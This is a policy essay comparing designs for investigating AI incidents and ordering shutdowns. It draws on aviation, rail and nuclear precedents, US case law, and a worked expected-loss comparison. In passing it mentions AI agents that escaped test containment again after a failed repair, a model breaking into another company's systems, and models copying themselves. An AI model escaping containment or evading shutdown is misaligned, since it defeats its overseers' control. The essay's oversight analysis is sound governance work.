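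Within two days of the January collision, the FAA temporarily restricted helicopters near Reagan National. NTSB staff searched aircraft position records and found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. They concluded that the helicopter route did not leave enough room between helicopters and planes using one of the runways. On 7 March, 37 days after the collision, the board approved two urgent recommendations to the FAA, including one to close part of the route whenever that runway was in use. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted them when the board made them public on 11 March, and the FAA permanently closed that part of the route within days.

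The investigation took nearly all of the 37 days, and the handover between the agencies took about a week. The FAA had held much of the same data for years without drawing the conclusion. A single agency might have moved faster in March 2025, but only if someone there had thought to examine the data.

The FAA went further in May, when it suspended the Army's training flights near the airport after two passenger jets had to abort landings because a helicopter was too close. Late in 2026 the Army planned to resume them. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* reports that Homendy publicly warned the flights could start as early as 1 December. After she and several lawmakers objected, the Army postponed the flights to a new target of January. The Army legally needed the FAA's approval, but the investigator's objection helped delay the plan before the FAA had received a formal request.

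In the other case, an electrical defect set fire to a railcar operated by SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, on 6 February 2025. Four more cars of the same type caught fire that year, two of them after SEPTA had tried to reduce the risk. On 30 September the NTSB urgently recommended, among other things, that SEPTA take the cars out of service until it had found and dealt with the causes. The Federal Railroad Administration responded almost at once with an emergency order that required inspections but let the cars keep running. The cars made up most of SEPTA's commuter fleet, so withdrawing them all would have stranded many people.

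If the NTSB had had the power to order a shutdown, the cars would presumably have stopped. It is hard to say whether that would have been better. No passenger had died, the inspections had some value, and the regulator had to consider commuters in a way the board did not. The case does show that an urgent recommendation can speed up the enforcer's decision without determining it.

### Ford's hands-free system

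Even a regulator willing to act has to learn what the investigators know. In 2026 the NTSB reached its findings on two crashes involving BlueCruise, a system that steers and brakes Ford cars while a driver supervises. In February 2024 a Mustang Mach-E using it hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed the other driver. A week later another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away in either crash, according to Skores in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

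The board blamed drivers' overreliance on the automation, among other things. It also found that the cameras meant to catch inattentive drivers had missed glances away from the road, and that no federal rule required such systems to record crash data. It sent recommendations to Ford, the Department of Transportation and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes car safety rules and can order recalls.

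NHTSA's own investigators had opened an inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024, so the government studied the same two crashes twice. This was wasteful, but it limited the loss of knowledge because NHTSA's staff could compare the NTSB's findings with their own. A regulator without its own investigators would have had to take the findings on trust or start again.

Some findings can still change meaning when they pass from an investigator to a regulator. The NTSB asks why a crash happened, while NHTSA must show a safety defect before it can force a recall. Ford responded to the NTSB's findings by saying that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise. That may be accurate, but the problem was that a system working as its designers intended let drivers stop paying attention. The statement still helps a company facing a regulator whose powers depend on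 defects. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty if a model's weights, filters and monitors all worked to specification and the harm came from how people relied on them.

An investigator can reduce the loss by staying involved after the report. The first draft of the ALERT Act left out the requirement that the NTSB's investigators thought most important, and their explanations helped to restore it. The FAA's staff also learn the facts as they emerge, because they are parties to many crash investigations. Companies can learn this way too. The NTSB counted 356 changes in 2025 that companies and agencies made during or because of its work without waiting for a formal recommendation. For example, after talking to investigators about the February fire, SEPTA wrote an emergency procedure telling its dispatchers what to do when smoke or fire appears on a train.

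### A model that changes within days

Aircraft change slowly. The DC-10 that crashed in 1974 had the same kind of door as the one that failed in 1972, so advice about the door was still worth following two years later. But an AI developer can replace a model in a week, and OpenAI retired its research model within five days of stopping the July tests. If a recommendation about that model had been answered after 90 days, the model would already have been retired.

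Requiring replies would therefore work only for advice about how a developer operates. A recommendation to isolate test environments, or to have someone outside the project review warnings from monitors, still applies to the next model, so a 90-day deadline is tolerable. The requirement would have to cover companies as well as government departments, because a developer can usually make these changes long before any agency writes a rule.

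Urgent recommendations suit a fast-changing system better, but 37 days may be too slow for a system that is spreading. If the number of running copies of a model doubled every week, there would be about 39 times as many after 37 days. An investigator would have to send the first warning within days, based on limited evidence, and correct it later.

The warning would also have to reach whoever runs the copies. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, one company can act for every user. If it has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them. The FAA can reach the owner of every American aircraft because owners must register, but no government keeps a comparable register of model copies. For published models, a public warning may be the only way to reach most users, and an order against the developer would do little to stop copies already downloaded.

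Interim orders carry over best to models that run on a company's own servers. The orders take effect at once, and stopping such a model can cost little if the company can return its customers to the previous version. If going back costs a third as much as a full stop, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 10 per cent to below 4 per cent. This applies only if the previous version does not have the same fault, which officials may not know on the first day.

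An order would need careful wording, because a developer could comply by withdrawing the named version and releasing a slightly altered one the next day. It would have to cover models derived from that version, or any model that shows the same behaviour. It should also require the developer to preserve the withdrawn version, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, because an update that fixes the fault can overwrite the best evidence of it.

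Lifting the order would be the difficult part. An inspector can look for four bolts, but there is usually no equally direct way to check that a model has stopped behaving dangerously. A developer can easily be wrong about this, as OpenAI was in early July, when agents escaped again within a day of the restart that followed its failed repair. Officials would need the investigators' explanation before lifting the order, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would give them at most 45 days to get it.

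## Separating the two jobs inside one agency

Officials could lift a shutdown order sooner if investigators worked nearby and explained their findings as they made them. The simplest way to arrange this is to employ both groups in one agency, but that agency may then have to judge its own decisions. Many governments try to limit this problem with an *internal wall*, a rule that keeps an organisation's investigators apart from its decision-makers. At an AI agency with such a wall, one team would work out why a model had broken into another company's systems, and officials who had taken no part in that work would decide whether to shut the model down.

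### Degrees of separation

A government can keep the two groups apart more or less completely.

| Arrangement | What the two groups still share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different staff | Managers, agency head, budget and reputation | A licensing board that has one member investigate and the others decide |
| Different chain of command | Agency head, budget and reputation | Hearing officers in US federal agencies |
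| Separate board in the same department | A cabinet secretary and the department's budget | The Cyber Safety Review Board, until 2025 |
| Independent agency | Only the president and Congress | The Chemical Safety Board |

The choice of structure matters most when the findings embarrass somebody senior. If the investigators and the officials who order shutdowns have the same manager, an official deciding on a shutdown may depend on the person who ran the investigation for her next promotion. Separate chains of command remove that pressure, but both still end with an agency head who has to defend the whole agency. Members of a separate board can publish what they like, though the secretary usually appoints them and can often remove them.

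### The wall in American law

Since 1946, American federal law has required agencies to separate investigators from decision-makers in some cases. Section 554(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from deciding that case or a factually related one, or advising on the decision. The employee may still appear in public proceedings as a witness or as counsel. The officer who hears the evidence cannot work under the investigators, and cannot consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have a chance to take part.

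In a 1950 deportation case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that one of the basic purposes of the Administrative Procedure Act was to stop the same person from acting as prosecutor and judge. The immigration inspector who presided over Wong Yang Sung's hearing had not investigated him, but his job included investigating other people. The Court ruled that the hearing had to follow the Act, but Congress exempted deportation hearings from it within months.

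In 2001, technical reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who wanted to shut the Davis-Besse plant lost a private vote to their managers. In a formal hearing under a rule like section 554(d), any reviewers who had investigated the plant could have testified but not voted, and the managers would have had to overrule them on the record. The company could also have challenged their evidence.

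However, the rule has large gaps, and an AI shutdown order could fall into several of them:

- It applies only if another law requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing.
- It does not cover decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests, which might include an order based on a failed safety evaluation.
- It does not cover applications for initial licences, so the same staff could examine a model and approve its release.
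- It does not bind the head of the agency or the members of a commission.

The last exemption would matter most under the AI Kill Switch Act. Even if section 554(d) applied, it would restrict the secretary's staff but leave the secretary free both to investigate and to order a shutdown. Congress would have to write any stricter separation into the bill.

### Why the Constitution allows a combined body

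The leading case on agencies that both investigate and judge is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board suspected Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, of practising under a false name, letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic and splitting fees. The board held a closed investigative hearing, where Larkin's lawyer could be present but could not question witnesses. It then scheduled a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the second hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation.

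The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court. It presumed that officials are honest and capable of changing their minds, and required anyone who claimed otherwise to show a real risk of bias. It pointed out that judges sign arrest warrants and later preside over the trials. Finding enough evidence to bring a charge is different from finding the charge true, so the board could drop the case after a full hearing without admitting it was wrong to start it. The Court did not think officials would normally be so "psychologically wedded" to their complaints that they would refuse to change position.

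The Court also cited a 1962 appeals court decision that is much closer to incident investigation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated air crashes before the NTSB existed, had published a report blaming a crash on pilot error. It then reviewed a decision to suspend that pilot's rating. The appeals court allowed this, partly because Congress had told the board to investigate every civil air accident. Given these precedents, Congress could almost certainly give one AI agency both jobs.

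The opinion leaves a company two possible grounds for challenging such an agency. A court can still find that the risk of unfairness is too high in a particular case. The justices also noted that allowing an official to review her own earlier decision "raises problems that are not present here". They cited rulings on parole and probation, in which the law required a review and someone other than the original official had to conduct it.

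The petition to the secretary under the AI Kill Switch Act is a review of that kind. *Withrow* supports this part of the bill least, though judges might well accept it because agencies often reconsider their own orders and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Congress could easily fix the problem by sending the petition to an official who had no part in the order.

### The limit the Court found in 2016

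The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) concerned an official who had acted as both prosecutor and judge in the same case. In 1986 Ronald Castille, the district attorney of Philadelphia, approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams for murder. Castille later became chief justice of Pennsylvania. In 2012 a lower court found that the prosecutors had withheld evidence, and it ordered a new sentencing hearing. Castille refused to withdraw from hearing the state's appeal and joined his colleagues in reinstating the death sentence.

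The Supreme Court ruled five to three that he should have withdrawn. It held that a judge who had "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in a critical decision cannot later judge the same case. The majority feared that he would want to preserve the result he had helped obtain and would trust his own impressions over the evidence before him. It used the phrase about officials being psychologically wedded to their positions, this time to describe a risk it considered unacceptable.

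The majority did not ask whether Castille was actually biased, because people find bias hard to detect in themselves. It also did not matter that nearly thirty years had passed. His vote had not been decisive, but he might still have persuaded his colleagues in private. For the same reason, an AI agency should not let an inspector who cleared a model sit on the panel reviewing an incident with that model, even without a vote. She should give evidence to the panel and then leave.

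Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that Castille had never before considered the question the court faced in 2012, which concerned evidence and filing deadlines rather than whether to seek the death penalty. An AI agency would often have the same difficulty deciding who has to step aside. An inspector may have tested a model's knowledge of chemical weapons without judging whether it can escape from a closed test. An agency that excluded everyone with any earlier connection to a model might have no experts left.

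SCOTUSblog's *Another step toward constitutionalizing recusal obligations* called the new rule narrow, and the Court did not discuss agencies. But *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that the ruling raises a substantial question about agencies. At the Federal Trade Commission, for example, commissioners may vote to bring a case and later vote on its outcome. *Withrow* seems to allow this, but a commissioner's vote to bring a case looks more like Castille's signature than an investigator's preliminary view.

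### Whom these rules protect

Larkin and Williams both challenged what the government was doing to them. The constitutional guarantee of due process protects people whose life, liberty or property the government wants to take, so a developer could invoke it against a needless shutdown. It offers little to the people a dangerous model might harm. If an agency leaves a model running because it doesn't want to admit that clearing the model was a mistake, the company has no reason to sue, and the future victims don't yet know they will be harmed.

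Courts are least likely to require an agency to separate the two jobs when it is reviewing its own earlier decision. Defensive bias is most worrying in those cases, so the public most needs the separation there. A law that created a combined AI body would therefore have to keep officials who had cleared a model, or decided not to stop it, from judging that decision after an incident.

Keeping investigators away from decisions also has a legal advantage. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court let the Commission on Civil Rights take complaints without naming the complainants to the officials they accused. Because the commission only found facts and could not penalise anyone, it didn't have to follow trial procedures. An AI investigator who could not order a shutdown could similarly hear an engineer in confidence. If one body did both jobs, it would usually have to give the company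 some chance to answer what the engineer said before relying on it in an order. Separating the staff within that body would help if the investigators gave the deciding officials only the evidence they were prepared to defend in a hearing.

### European competition cases

The European Commission, which can investigate and restrict AI models under the AI Act, has long held similar combined powers in competition law. It investigates suspected cartels, brings the charges and imposes the fines. Wouter Wils, a Commission official, weighed this system against an alternative in which judges would decide the cases, in *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function* (2004). He identified three reasons why an authority that judges its own cases might find violations too readily:

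- Officials tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe.
- After years of work on a case, they want a result that justifies the effort.
- The authority wants to show that it is active.

He weighed these against efficiency, because a combined authority has to learn a complicated case only once. That advantage would be larger for AI, where a second team might need weeks to understand millions of words of logs.

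A fresh team inside the authority should reduce the first two biases, since it has no existing theory of the case and no years of effort to justify. It would still share the third, which belongs to the whole organisation. An AI agency might have the opposite wish, to show that its clearances were sound, but new staff would not remove that either.

The European Commission has tried something like this. In 2002 the EU's courts overturned three of its decisions to block mergers, criticising its economic analysis and use of evidence. The Commission then appointed a chief economist outside the case teams and began using panels of uninvolved officials to test the teams' conclusions. It made these changes only after losing in court, which suggests that internal separation works better when someone outside the agency can expose its failures.

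In a later paper, *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, Wils concluded that European human rights law gave no grounds for abandoning the combined system. He worked for the Commission, so he was not a detached judge of that system. The European Court of Human Rights had accepted in 2011 that an administrative authority could impose a competition fine, provided a court could later review the whole decision. American judges reviewing a final shutdown order under the FRONTIER Act would have less freedom.

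### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 to investigate computer intrusions the way the NTSB investigates plane crashes. It sat inside the Department of Homeland Security and relied on CISA for support. Its 15 members were government officials and private experts, including company executives, and all had other jobs. The board could not compel evidence.

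The board's first report, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used in programs worldwide. The second, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a gang that extorted large companies. A Federal Communications Commission task force drew on that report when it warned phone companies about criminals who take over other people's numbers. In January 2024, three outside witnesses gave their views of the board's work in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

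Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, said the board's two reports amounted to advice to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", which the industry already knew. She said they did not trace where each process had failed. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators. If the NTSB worked like the board, she said, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would investigate plane crashes.

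Wheeler thought the board should have subpoena power only after it became independent, because until then companies might use the power against competitors and officials might use it to regulate indirectly. John Miller, who represented a trade group of 80 large technology companies, also opposed the power, partly because it would make CISA an adversary of companies that shared information with it voluntarily. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disagreed because he thought subpoenas were a normal tool for an investigator who does not punish anyone.

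Herr also distinguished independence in conducting an investigation from independence in choosing what to investigate. The board's history shows why the second kind matters. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used a software update to enter federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. A full review would have had to examine why CISA's detection system missed the hackers. The board took up Log4j instead and never reported on SolarWinds. Log4j was an urgent problem that winter, and there is no proof that the department was protecting itself, but the board would have been more credible if its choice of cases had been independent.

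Three months after the hearing, the board published a much stronger report on a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read senior American officials' messages. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president then told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. A part-time board inside a department, without subpoena power, could therefore criticise one of the government's largest suppliers and get a response, though it did not have to criticise its own department to the same degree.

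In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board's members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies, and they never finished their report. The department could stop them with a memo because Congress had never put the board into law. The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress did create by law, has survived repeated proposals to abolish it. Being established by law may protect an investigator from closure more than being housed in a separate agency does. The ROOT CAUSE Act would establish its board by law, though inside CISA.

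### The nuclear commission's own investigators

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that it should not investigate accidents at plants it had licensed. During the 1980s members of Congress proposed an independent nuclear investigator modeled on the NTSB, but Congress never created one. From 1985 the commission sent its own incident investigation teams to the most serious events, choosing staff who had not been significantly involved in overseeing the plant. The first team went to Davis-Besse, which had lost the water supply to its steam generators that June.

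This arrangement gave the two jobs to different staff, which had advantages. The team could begin at once, its members understood reactors, and the commission could act on its findings without waiting for another agency. But the separation did not stop the commission from making a poor decision about the same plant sixteen years later.

After workers found the cavity in the Davis-Besse reactor lid in 2002, the commission again asked staff who did not normally oversee the plant to draw the lessons. They frankly reported that the agency had failed to use information it already had, and made about 50 recommendations. Yet GAO found in 2004 that the commission still had not dealt with weaknesses in how it decided whether to shut a plant. The reviewers had been more useful on inspections and corrosion than on the shutdown decision, which embarrassed managers most.

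Hubert Bell, the inspector general, did examine that decision. An inspector general works inside an agency but also reports to Congress, and the agency's head generally cannot stop an investigation. The commissioners could therefore reject Bell's findings but not block his investigation. A president can still remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

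### What a wall can keep out

Separating the two jobs within one agency is most useful for stopping officials from judging their own work. In the earlier example, the embarrassment of reversing a clearance raised an inspector's threshold for a shutdown from an estimated risk of 10 per cent to 30 per cent. Suppose half of that embarrassment is her own and half is the agency's, because it published the clearance. A colleague who takes over the decision is affected only by the agency's half, so the colleague's threshold is 20 per cent. At an estimated risk of 25 per cent, the colleague would shut the model down and the inspector would not.

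Nobody can measure how much of the embarrassment belongs to the agency and how much to the original inspector. The agency's share is probably larger when the clearance was prominent or the head of the agency defended it in public. A new inspector may then change little, because she shares the agency's reputation and her budget depends on the same chief. An official at another agency would have neither kind of embarrassment.

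A wall between investigators and the officials who decide on shutdowns is less effective against persuasion. A company still needs to convince only those officials, and a strict wall may prevent the investigators from privately warning them that the company's account is misleading. The investigators should therefore be able to answer the company's submission in writing, on the record, before the agency drops an order. Making that record public would also let outsiders see when the agency's chief had overruled the investigators.

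The wall also requires enough staff for both sides. An agency as short of specialists as CISA might have to borrow them from the office that tests models before release, and moving people between the two sides can breach the wall even when everyone behaves well. *Withrow* mentions a case in which a securities commissioner was about to judge a matter he had helped investigate as an employee. The appeals court found this unconstitutional.

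AI tools could weaken the separation between investigators and deciding officials in a less visible way. If both groups used copies of the same model to read the logs, they could miss the same evidence, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The agency could give the two groups different models, but someone in each group would also need to read some of the logs without any model.

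## A worked comparison of four designs

A separate investigator may receive better evidence and has fewer decisions to defend, but separation also gives the company a second body to persuade and adds a handover that takes time. A small calculation can compare these effects on one scale and show which assumptions decide the result. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates, because nobody has measured how often regulators drop a justified shutdown.

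### The assumptions

This comparison uses 1,000 hypothetical AI systems, each involved in an incident. Of these, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, so the chance of danger is 0.2 before anyone investigates. A missed danger counts as a loss of 10 units and a needless shutdown as a loss of 1. A sound investigation flags 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and 10 per cent of the safe ones, which makes 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms. Nobody shuts down an unflagged system.

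- **Design A** is a single unbiased body that runs a sound investigation and stops every system it flags.
- **Design B** is a combined body. Companies tell it less, so it flags only 70 per cent of the dangerous systems. It drops one flag in five to protect its own earlier decisions, and companies talk it out of one in five of the rest.
- **Design C** is an investigator and a separate enforcer who must both agree to a stop. The investigation is sound and neither body is defensive, but a company has a one in five chance of talking each of them out of a flag.
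- **Design D** has the same two bodies, but either can keep a stop in force, so a company has to persuade both.

These assumptions favor separation. The evidence is mixed on whether companies tell an investigator more if she cannot punish them, and a separate enforcer has its own past decisions to defend.

### The four results

Design A stops 180 dangerous systems and misses 20, for a loss of 20 × 10 = 200 units. Its 80 needless shutdowns add another 80. The total loss is 280 units for 1,000 systems, or 0.28 per system.

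Design B starts with 140 correct flags and 80 false alarms. A flag survives both defensiveness and persuasion with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so on average the body stops 89.6 dangerous systems and 51.2 safe ones. The 110.4 dangerous systems it misses cost 1,104, and the safe systems it stops add 51.2, for a total of 1,155.2, or about 1.16 per system.

Design C starts with 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms. A flagged system is stopped only if the company persuades neither body, which again has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The bodies stop 115.2 dangerous systems and 51.2 safe ones. They miss 84.8 dangerous systems, for a total of 848 + 51.2 = 899.2, or about 0.90 per system.

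In design D a flag fails only if the company persuades both bodies, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other 96 per cent of flags stand, so the two bodies stop 172.8 dangerous systems and 76.8 safe ones, and miss 27.2 dangerous ones. Counting each missed dangerous system as 10 and each stopped safe system as 1, the total is 272 + 76.8 = 348.8, or about 0.35 per system.

| Design | Dangers missed per 1,000 | Needless shutdowns per 1,000 | Expected loss per system |
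|---|---|---|---|
| A: one unbiased body | 20 | 80 | 0.28 |
| B: combined body | 110.4 | 51.2 | 1.16 |
| C: both must agree | 84.8 | 51.2 | 0.90 |
| D: either can keep a stop | 27.2 | 76.8 | 0.35 |

A shorter formula gives the same answers. Never stopping anything would cost 2 per system. Acting on every flag from a sound investigation saves 1.8 in missed dangers and costs 0.08 in needless shutdowns, a net gain of 1.72. If *x* is the share of flags that end in a lasting stop, the expected loss is

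2 − 1.72*x*.

Designs A, C and D differ only in *x*, which is 1 for A, 0.64 for C and 0.96 for D. Design B also has an *x* of 0.64, but its weaker evidence reduces the gain from acting on every flag to 1.32.

Designs B and C would therefore tie if they had the same evidence, because B loses one flag in five to defensiveness and C loses one in five to a second body that can be persuaded. C's whole lead of 0.256 comes from the assumption that companies tell an investigator more when she cannot shut them down. Changing the rule from "both must agree" to "either can keep a stop in force" gains about 0.55, more than twice as much, without changing who investigates.

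### Stopping first

A cruder policy would stop every system after an incident and never restart it. With the same numbers, this would cost 800 units for the safe systems, or 0.80 per system, which is less than either B or C. An official facing these costs should stop a system if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and before any investigation that chance is 20 per cent. This result does not justify adopting the crude policy, since C costs less once a needless shutdown costs more than about 1.13. But an official with these odds should order an interim shutdown on the first day, then let the systems that the investigation clears restart, because only 20 of the 740 unflagged systems, or 2.7 per cent, are dangerous, which is below the 9 per cent threshold.

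Design D suits that sequence best because the stop begins before the two bodies have finished arguing and ends only when both are satisfied. However, the model leaves out the losses from keeping a safe system switched off while the investigators work, which could be large if the system is widely used.

### Changing one number at a time

| Input | Starting value | Where the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
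| Cost of a needless shutdown | 1 | Above 22.5, C beats D; C always beats B |
| Cost of a missed danger | 10 | Below 0.44, C beats D |
| Share of systems that are dangerous | 20% | Below 1.1%, C beats D |
| Dangerous systems that B flags | 70% | Above 90%, B beats C; B never beats D |
| Chance that B drops a flag out of defensiveness | 20% | Even at zero, C beats B, by 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Chance that a company persuades C's enforcer | 20% | Above 39%, B beats C |

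The first three rows describe the same point. A sound investigation produces 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms. Acting on all of them prevents 1,800 units of harm, so it stops being worthwhile once each of the 80 needless shutdowns does more than 22.5 units of harm. Above that threshold, C beats D only because it acts on fewer flags, and ignoring every flag would be better still. As long as a flag is worth acting on, a rule that lets a persuaded body cancel it does harm.

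The last row is the most likely to matter in practice. An enforcer who has read only a summary may be easier to mislead, and she may also have good reasons to refuse, as the railroad regulator did with SEPTA's cars. If she rejects two sound flags in five, for whatever reason, the combined body does better despite its poorer evidence and its defensiveness. If the enforcer in C were as defensive as the combined body, C's loss would rise to about 1.12, erasing almost all of its lead.

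Delay also reduces C's lead. If waiting for the enforcer causes an average of 0.1 units of harm per system each week, C's advantage of 0.256 lasts about two and a half weeks. That figure slightly overstates the harm from delay, because it includes dangerous systems that C never stops, whose harm the model has already counted in full. If a dangerous system does 0.5 units of harm a week and only those that C stops late are counted, the lead lasts nearly four and a half weeks. If the weekly harm of 0.1 doubled each week, as it might for a model that was copying itself, the lead would be gone before the end of the second week. The handover after the collision near Reagan National took about one week, and a delay of that length would leave C ahead under any of these assumptions.

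### If the company persuades both bodies at once

Design D looks good largely because the two bodies are assumed to be independent. They may not be if both read the same report or rely on the same AI model.

Let *r* be the probability that a company persuades both bodies about the same flag. *r* is 0.04 if their judgements are independent and 0.2 if they always react alike. The loss is 0.28 + 1.72*r* in design D and 2 − 1.72(0.6 + *r*) in design C.

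| Probability of persuading both | C: both must agree | D: either can keep a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (unrelated) | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.12 (halfway) | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 (always alike) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

When the two bodies always react alike, they act as one body, and the rule for combining them makes no difference. Dependence between the bodies makes D worse and C better, but it never makes C better than D.

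D also loses its advantage if the company can persuade the investigator before she sends her flag, because the enforcer then has no flag to uphold. One flag in five disappears, and D's loss is again 0.62. The two bodies keep their advantage only if a flag reaches both, with the underlying logs, before the company has argued with either.

The investigator in design D can keep a stop in force, which gives her a share of the shutdown power, so companies might be as guarded with her as with a combined body. If that cut the correct flags from 90 to 70 per cent, D's loss would rise to 0.73. If each body also dropped one flag in five out of defensiveness, the loss would be 0.85, slightly lower than C's loss without these handicaps. D would do as badly as B only if the two bodies also gave way on exactly the same flags.

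So far in this comparison, persuasion has only kept systems running, but rivals and politicians may want a safe system kept off. Suppose they can persuade each body to hold 5 per cent of the safe systems that the investigation cleared. Under D, where one body is enough to keep a system off, about 70 more safe systems per 1,000 would stay off and the loss would rise by about 0.07. Under C the increase would be negligible. This would be a much more serious objection to D if each needless shutdown carried a large loss.

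### When the second body looks for itself

In design C the enforcer can only confirm or cancel somebody else's flag. A second body that ran its own tests would add information, which would make the case for requiring agreement much stronger.

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared these two decision rules for companies choosing projects. A project needs two approvals in what they called a hierarchy, but only one in a polyarchy. Each reviewer judges the project separately and passes on only a verdict. A hierarchy rejects more good projects, and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones. The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so a single approval should be enough if a project with one vote for and one against is worth accepting on average.

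Here the "project" is a shutdown. Let two unbiased bodies each run a sound investigation, with unrelated errors. Their verdicts would fall out as follows:

| Verdicts | Dangerous systems | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 162 | 8 |
| One flags | 36 | 144 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 648 |

Stopping the systems with split verdicts prevents 36 × 10 = 360 units of loss and adds 144 through needless shutdowns, so either body should be able to order a stop. The loss is then 0.17 units per system, against 0.39 if both must agree and 0.28 with a single investigation. If a needless shutdown causes a loss of more than 2.5 units, requiring agreement is better.

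That threshold is far lower than 22.5. A developer could plausibly argue that switching off a model used by hospitals and payroll systems does more than a quarter as much harm as missing a danger, especially if the danger is modest. Two full investigations that must agree would then be a reasonable choice, but two investigations and one persuadable enforcer would not, because the enforcer adds another chance of error without adding evidence.

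For project choice, Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, thought the conditions that favour a single approval were more plausible. This does not settle the matter for shutdowns, where the consequences are different. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes the underlying trade-off, in which a committee of fixed size approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones when it requires wider agreement.

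Whether requiring wider agreement makes an organisation more cautious depends on what happens when people disagree. If every engineer must approve a rocket launch, one doubter can prevent it, but the same rule applied to a shutdown lets one doubter keep a dangerous system running. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, used a theory that covers both wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act to study NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Lawmakers who copy a "both must sign" rule from launches or licences into a shutdown law would reverse its effect.

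Sah and Stiglitz also showed that enough fallible reviewers, arranged in the right layers, could screen projects almost perfectly, and that only cost prevents this. AI agents would make reviewers cheap. But the result holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and a thousand copies of one model would probably make mostly the same mistakes.

### Models in which the company pays

Economists have mainly modelled the separation of regulators as a defence against bribery and other favours. Their models cannot be used to estimate how easily a persuasive argument would mislead an official, but they explain why two bodies might be harder to win over than one, which the calculation above assumes.

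Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can limit their ability to make wasteful deals with the firm. The result holds only if regulators make offers that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. According to Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, separation works because each of two regulators holds only part of the firm's secret, so neither can strike an efficient bargain for keeping quiet.

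Hiriart and colleagues' own model is the closest to AI oversight. A firm can take costly care to make an accident less likely, and the government pays it a reward if no accident happens. An inspector may check the firm beforehand, and an investigator may check it after an accident. If the inspector catches the firm being careless, the firm loses the reward, so it may offer her money to stay silent.

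After a successful bribe, there may be no accident, an accident that the later investigation fails to explain, or an accident that it does explain. If the inspector is also the investigator, the firm can spread its payments over all three cases. A separate and honest investigator would discover any payment made in the third case, so the firm must pay the whole bribe in the other two. Those payments are then larger and, by assumption, disproportionately harder to hide.

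In an example with invented figures, the three outcomes are equally likely, the firm is willing to pay $60,000 on average, and the effort of hiding a payment of *t* thousand dollars destroys *t*²/200 thousand dollars of its value. A combined body receives $60,000 whatever happens, which is worth $42,000 to it after hiding costs. A separate inspector receives $90,000 two times out of three, which is worth $49,500 to her after hiding costs, or $33,000 on average across the three outcomes. The government can therefore keep her honest with a $33,000 reward for reporting the firm, while a combined body would need $42,000.

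Separation's advantage disappears if officials are honest, or if large bribes are no harder to hide, in proportion, than small ones. The basic model also assumes that each monitor expects the other to stay honest. When Hiriart and colleagues let the firm bribe the investigator too, the government had to pay her as well, and separation was still better only under some conditions, such as frequent inspections. This case is similar to a company persuading both bodies at once, but with bribes. Separation also led to more investigations and probably larger budgets, so it has to save enough to cover the cost of a new agency.

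They cite Canada, where the transport department set aviation standards, licensed airlines and investigated crashes until the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The example shows that their question arises in practice, but it does not test their answer. In their model, investigating after an accident has no use if officials are honest, because nobody learns anything that could prevent the next one. For the NTSB, and for any AI body that copied it, that learning is the main reason to investigate.

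The idea of a later check also applies to persuasion. A developer that tells an inspector a convenient half-truth runs a greater risk if an outside investigator with access to the logs will examine the same events after an accident. The check protects less against mistaken arguments than against bribes, because a mistaken argument doesn't have to stay hidden to work and can persuade the second body just as it persuaded the first.

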